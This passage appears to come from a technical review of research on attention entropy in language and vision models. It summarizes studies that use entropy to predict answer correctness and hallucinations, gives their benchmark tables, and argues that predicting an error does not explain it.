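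The evidence suggests that performance depends more on whether attention suits the task than on its level of entropy. Baherwani and colleagues tested this on an artificial bit task. When each output depended on 8 of 16 input bits, an ordinary model had made almost no progress after 10,000 training steps. With extra attention on the correct bits, it learned the task in under 1,000. Equal attention to 8 of 16 positions has a normalized entropy of 0.75, so the pattern that helped was fairly diffuse.

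Few of these experiments tested interpretability. Araabi and colleagues measured BLEU, Jha and Reagen mainly perplexity, Zhai and colleagues stability and task performance, and Zayed and colleagues fairness and performance. None checked whether the sharper or flatter attention was a better guide to the model's decisions, or asked people to use it. Attanasio and colleagues came closest to such a test with their list of suspicious words. The experiment on sparse post-training of GPT-2 tested whether circuits became simpler, but it removed connections instead of lowering entropy.

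*CAMAL* (2026) includes a suitable test of attention in a vision model. It trains the model to attend to the relevant region of an image, using masks that mark the region. It then removes and inserts pixels in order of their attention and measures the change in the model's confidence. On this test, attention was more faithful than with ordinary training or an earlier method of supervising attention. According to the paper, recent work on supervised attention had not included such tests. The results support training attention toward the right place, which isn't the same as lowering its entropy.

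Higher entropy may make attention-based explanations harder to manipulate. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) proves that the largest possible difference between two attention maps shrinks as their minimum entropy rises. Sharp maps can highlight entirely different tokens, but nearly uniform maps must look alike, so an attacker who makes small changes to the input has less room to alter a flat map. A perfectly uniform map is the most stable, but it gives the reader no information about which tokens mattered.

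## Whether attention entropy predicts correct answers in language models

Attention entropy could help predict whether an answer is correct, even if it doesn't show how the model reached it. Several 2026 studies tested this on language models. Earlier researchers had similarly used entropy to estimate translation quality. Detectors based on entropy can predict errors fairly well, but the best ones combine many attention heads, and lower entropy doesn't always mean an answer is more likely to be correct.

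### A detector that combines many heads

In February 2026, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues published a detector in *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness* (2026), which they later renamed *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*. They compute the Rényi entropy of order 2 for every head at every token, then average it over the tokens of the answer. This gives one number per head, and a logistic regression combines these numbers into a probability that the answer is correct:

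$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_k\beta_k\bar H_k)}}$$

Here $\bar H_k$ is the average entropy of head *k*. The regression, with its intercept *b* and coefficients β, is fitted to answers that the researchers have marked right or wrong. If a head's coefficient is negative, lower entropy in that head raises the predicted probability. Training penalizes large coefficients, which sets many of them to zero, so the detector uses only some of the heads.

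The researchers tested two Llama and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (combining facts from supplied passages) and MedMCQA (multiple-choice medical questions). They trained on 50,000 examples per dataset.

The main comparison was with Lookback Lens, an earlier method that measures how each head divides its attention between the supplied text and the newly generated text. The table gives the AUROC (also called AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a correct answer above an incorrect one. For the "new dataset" columns, the researchers trained the detector on one dataset and tested it on the others.

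| Model | Head entropy, same dataset | Lookback Lens, same dataset | Head entropy, new dataset | Lookback Lens, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

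An average of 0.88 is high enough to help decide, for instance, which answers a person should check. On a new dataset it falls to 0.76. That is still better than Lookback Lens, but the large drop matters to anyone who can't collect marked answers for each new subject.

Head entropy also beat the best untrained measures, such as the average probability of the answer's tokens, by 0.07 to 0.21. That comparison is less fair, because only head entropy was trained on marked answers. Its average advantage over other methods that also train a logistic regression was only 0.02.

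### The direction varies by head and by study

Ostmeier and colleagues expected lower attention entropy to be a sign of a correct answer. They reasoned that training tends to change unstable attention patterns, so the low-entropy patterns that remain are more likely to reflect something the model has learned well. As they predicted, entropy fell during training in a small OLMo model. But in the trained detectors, higher entropy counted toward a correct answer in some heads and against it in others. They say their theory doesn't fully explain this.

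Part of the reason may be that a head's coefficient in a regression depends on which other heads are included. Suppose head B has an entropy of 1 on short questions and 2 on long ones, whether or not the answer is right. Head A has the same entropy as B, plus 0.5 when the answer is wrong. A detector can then identify every wrong answer by subtracting A's entropy from B's. B gets a positive coefficient because it corrects for the length of the question, even though its entropy alone does not predict correctness.

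The theory is also less clear-cut than the first version of the paper suggests. It equates Rényi entropy with the overall size of the softmax derivatives (the square root of the sum of their squares). When attention is spread equally over *n* positions, that size is √(*n* − 1)/*n*. Going from 2 positions to 100 lowers it from 0.5 to 0.10 while raising the entropy from 0.69 to 4.61 nats, so very diffuse attention is also stable by this measure.

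*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (Van Dijk, 2026) used nearly the same method and found that *wrong* answers tended to have more concentrated attention. Van Dijk subtracted each head's entropy from its maximum, averaged the result over the answer's tokens and trained the same kind of regression. The AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.95 across three models and four datasets. The difference between right and wrong answers came mainly from the most concentrated cases. One possible reason is that a model can focus strongly on a misleading token.

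The useful heads also varied by dataset, and no head was selected for all four. When van Dijk removed the 50 most influential heads from the detector for Llama 3.2 on TriviaQA, the AUROC didn't fall (0.858 before, 0.872 after). Many heads therefore contain overlapping information about correctness, and a large coefficient doesn't show that a head is essential to the detector, much less to the model's answer.

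Other studies found that wrong answers had more diffuse attention. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) used a single measure, the entropy of the last token's attention in the first layer, averaged over the heads. On HaluEval-QA, which supplies relevant knowledge with each question, this measure separated hallucinated answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94, depending on the model. The paper explains that attention concentrates on the relevant tokens when the supplied text supports the answer. In the first layer, this may be little more than matching words in the answer to words in the text. The result didn't hold on datasets without such a text.

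*Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) likewise found more diffuse attention in hallucinated responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but no noticeable change in Phi and Qwen models. A rule such as "trust the answer if entropy is low" would therefore work only for some models and datasets.

### Hard questions and long answers

Attention also tends to be more diffuse on questions that many models get wrong. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 14 models 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and measured each question's difficulty by how many models answered it correctly. For six of the models, they averaged attention entropy over all heads and layers on 200 questions. The correlation between entropy and the number of models that answered correctly ranged from −0.41 to −0.48.

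The result is impressively consistent across models from different developers, but entropy accounts for only about 17–23% of the variation in difficulty. Usama and Chang describe the result as correlational, and they used raw entropy, which tends to be higher for longer questions. Difficulty also differs from error, since a model can correctly answer a question that most others get wrong.

Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, measured how entropy changed as four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false beliefs. Attention entropy rose in all four models, by 0.28 to 0.72 nats between the first and last fifth of an answer. The entropy of the output probabilities fell in two models and rose in the other two, so more diffuse attention didn't mean that a model was becoming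 less certain.

Some of that rise is expected, because later tokens have more positions to attend to. Gemma had the highest attention entropy and the largest share of hallucinations in the incorrect categories, but the comparison covers only four models, whose average answer lengths ranged from 26 to 431 tokens. Adeseye and colleagues didn't report whether entropy differed between one model's right and wrong answers. They conclude that no single measure explains truthfulness.

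### Lowering entropy when a text is split into pieces

Correlations like these don't show whether diffuse attention causes errors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing this in *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor*, which Usama and Chang cite. They studied parallel context encoding, which saves computation by splitting a long text into pieces and processing each separately. Tokens in one piece can't attend to the others, but the question at the end can attend to all of them.

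Models that weren't trained this way do much worse. When texts of about 8,000 tokens were split into eight pieces, Llama 3.1 8B's success at retrieving specific facts fell from 99.5% to 41%. With 32 pieces, it fell to zero. Splitting the text also raised the entropy of the question's attention. In language modeling, the correlation between entropy and perplexity was about 0.95, so higher entropy went with worse predictions.

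To test whether the correlation was causal, Zhang and colleagues lowered the entropy in two ways. First, they added the same short prefix to every piece, which replaced the separate attention sinks with a shared one. Second, they let the model attend only to the pieces with the highest attention weights. Both methods improved performance. The table shows the effect of selecting pieces when the text is split into 64 pieces, with scores given as percentages of correct answers.

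| Task | Ordinary attention | All 64 pieces | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from examples in the text | 66.0 | 10.8 | 26.0 | 33.0 | 36.0 | 28.6 |
| Answering from supplied documents | 60.3 | 33.0 | 45.8 | 48.5 | 48.8 | 44.5 |
| Retrieving specific facts | 99.5 | 0.0 | 21.6 | 24.9 | 14.7 | 5.3 |

This is good evidence that unusually diffuse attention was part of the problem. But the narrowest selection never performed best, and the best number of pieces depended on the task. Selection sometimes lowered entropy below its level under ordinary attention, yet it didn't fully restore performance. Both methods also change more than entropy, because selection removes irrelevant text and the prefix changes the key and value vectors.

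*$S^3$* (2026) provides a smaller piece of evidence in the same direction, from modified versions of the Qwen3-30B-A3B model. On 4,326 short factual questions, the version with the lowest attention entropy was wrong on 78.7% of the questions it answered, compared with 80.4% for the original and 81.3% for the version with the highest entropy. These differences are small, and the modifications also changed how often the model answered. The highest-entropy version left 675 questions unanswered, compared with 116 for the original.

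### Choosing layers and training tokens by entropy

If low attention entropy marked the parts of a model with reliable information, selecting those parts should help consistently. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) tried this with layers in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*. They modified DoLa, a method that compares the word probabilities in a model's final layer with those in an earlier layer and gives higher scores to words that became more likely between the two. DoLa picks the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones. Sakai and colleagues instead picked the layer with the highest or lowest attention entropy.

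The table shows scores on TruthfulQA for a measure that allows several correct options per question.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | Highest entropy | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 40.4 | 56.5 | 55.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 42.7 | 59.0 | 60.4 | 60.7 |
| LLaMA-33B | 47.1 | 57.7 | 57.8 | 57.6 |
| LLaMA-65B | 46.5 | 58.7 | 59.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 47.5 | 57.7 | 57.6 | 58.2 |
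| Mistral-7B | 48.0 | 56.3 | 56.3 | 56.3 |

Both choices beat ordinary decoding in every model, and neither was consistently better. On a stricter measure with only one correct option, choosing the highest entropy in LLaMA-33B did slightly worse than ordinary decoding (29.0 versus 30.4).

Most of the gain evidently comes from comparing layers, rather than from which layer is selected. The large advantage of the lowest-entropy layer in LLaMA-7B doesn't show that low-entropy layers are accurate either, because the method lowers a word's score more when the selected layer gives that word more probability.

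Li and colleagues used attention entropy to select tokens instead of layers. They trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes solutions to mathematics problems and learns from whether the final answer is right. They compared the usual method, which updates the model using every token in a solution, with using only the 20% of tokens with the lowest or highest normalized attention entropy.

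| Tokens used in training | Average score on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| All | 34.4 |
| Random 20% | 33.7 |
| Lowest-entropy 20% | 31.7 |
| Highest-entropy 20% | 22.1 |
| All, with weight shifting from low to high entropy | 37.4 |

Training on low-entropy tokens was stable but did worse than training on a random selection of tokens. Training on high-entropy tokens broke down in five of eight runs. The other three averaged 35.8, slightly above training on all tokens, but this average makes the method look better than it is because it leaves out the failed runs. The best results came from emphasizing low-entropy tokens early in training and high-entropy tokens later. Tokens with diffuse attention can therefore be useful to learn from, particularly once training is stable.

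### Why predicting an error doesn't explain it

A detector can use attention entropy to flag a wrong answer without revealing why the model gave it. Suppose a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, and a detector assigns that answer a 20% chance of being correct. The warning is useful, but the detector could assign the same 20% whether the model never learned the capital, confused it with the largest city, or misread the question.

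Some of the signal these detectors measure is present before the model answers. The detector of Ostmeier and colleagues reached an average AUROC of 0.74 using only the question's tokens, compared with 0.63 for a detector based on the model's internal vectors. Van Dijk's detector reached 0.77 on TriviaQA from the prompt alone. At that stage, a detector can identify the kind of question the model tends to get wrong, but it can't show why the model will say "Sydney" instead of "Melbourne".

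Information that predicts correctness may also have little influence on the answer. Usama and Chang trained classifiers to predict from one model's internal vectors whether its answer was right, then applied them to other models. The classifiers were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers removed the part of the vectors that best predicted correctness, only 1.5% of answers changed, or 5.5% in a test with more questions. This evidence is limited, because the classifiers only slightly outperformed that baseline and the model may use the information in a form that the method didn't remove. Still, it shows why a successful predictor isn't enough to explain an answer. Van Dijk likewise describes his own detector as a predictive signal and not an explanation.

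To show that attention entropy explains errors as well as predicting them, researchers would first have to specify which heads matter and whether higher or lower entropy in those heads goes with wrong answers, then confirm this on new questions. Next, they would have to change the attention of those heads while leaving the rest of the model alone. If the heads cause the errors, this should change wrong answers more often than equally large changes to other heads. Moving attention to different tokens without changing the entropy would show whether the errors depend on how focused the attention is or on which tokens receive it.

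Researchers would also have to trace what information the heads pass on and how later layers use it. In the example, they might find that one head retrieves Australia's largest city when the question asks for the capital. Blocking that information should then make "Canberra" more likely. If this explanation is right, the model should also name Toronto as the capital of Canada and Istanbul as the capital of Turkey, but answer correctly for France, where the capital is also the largest city.
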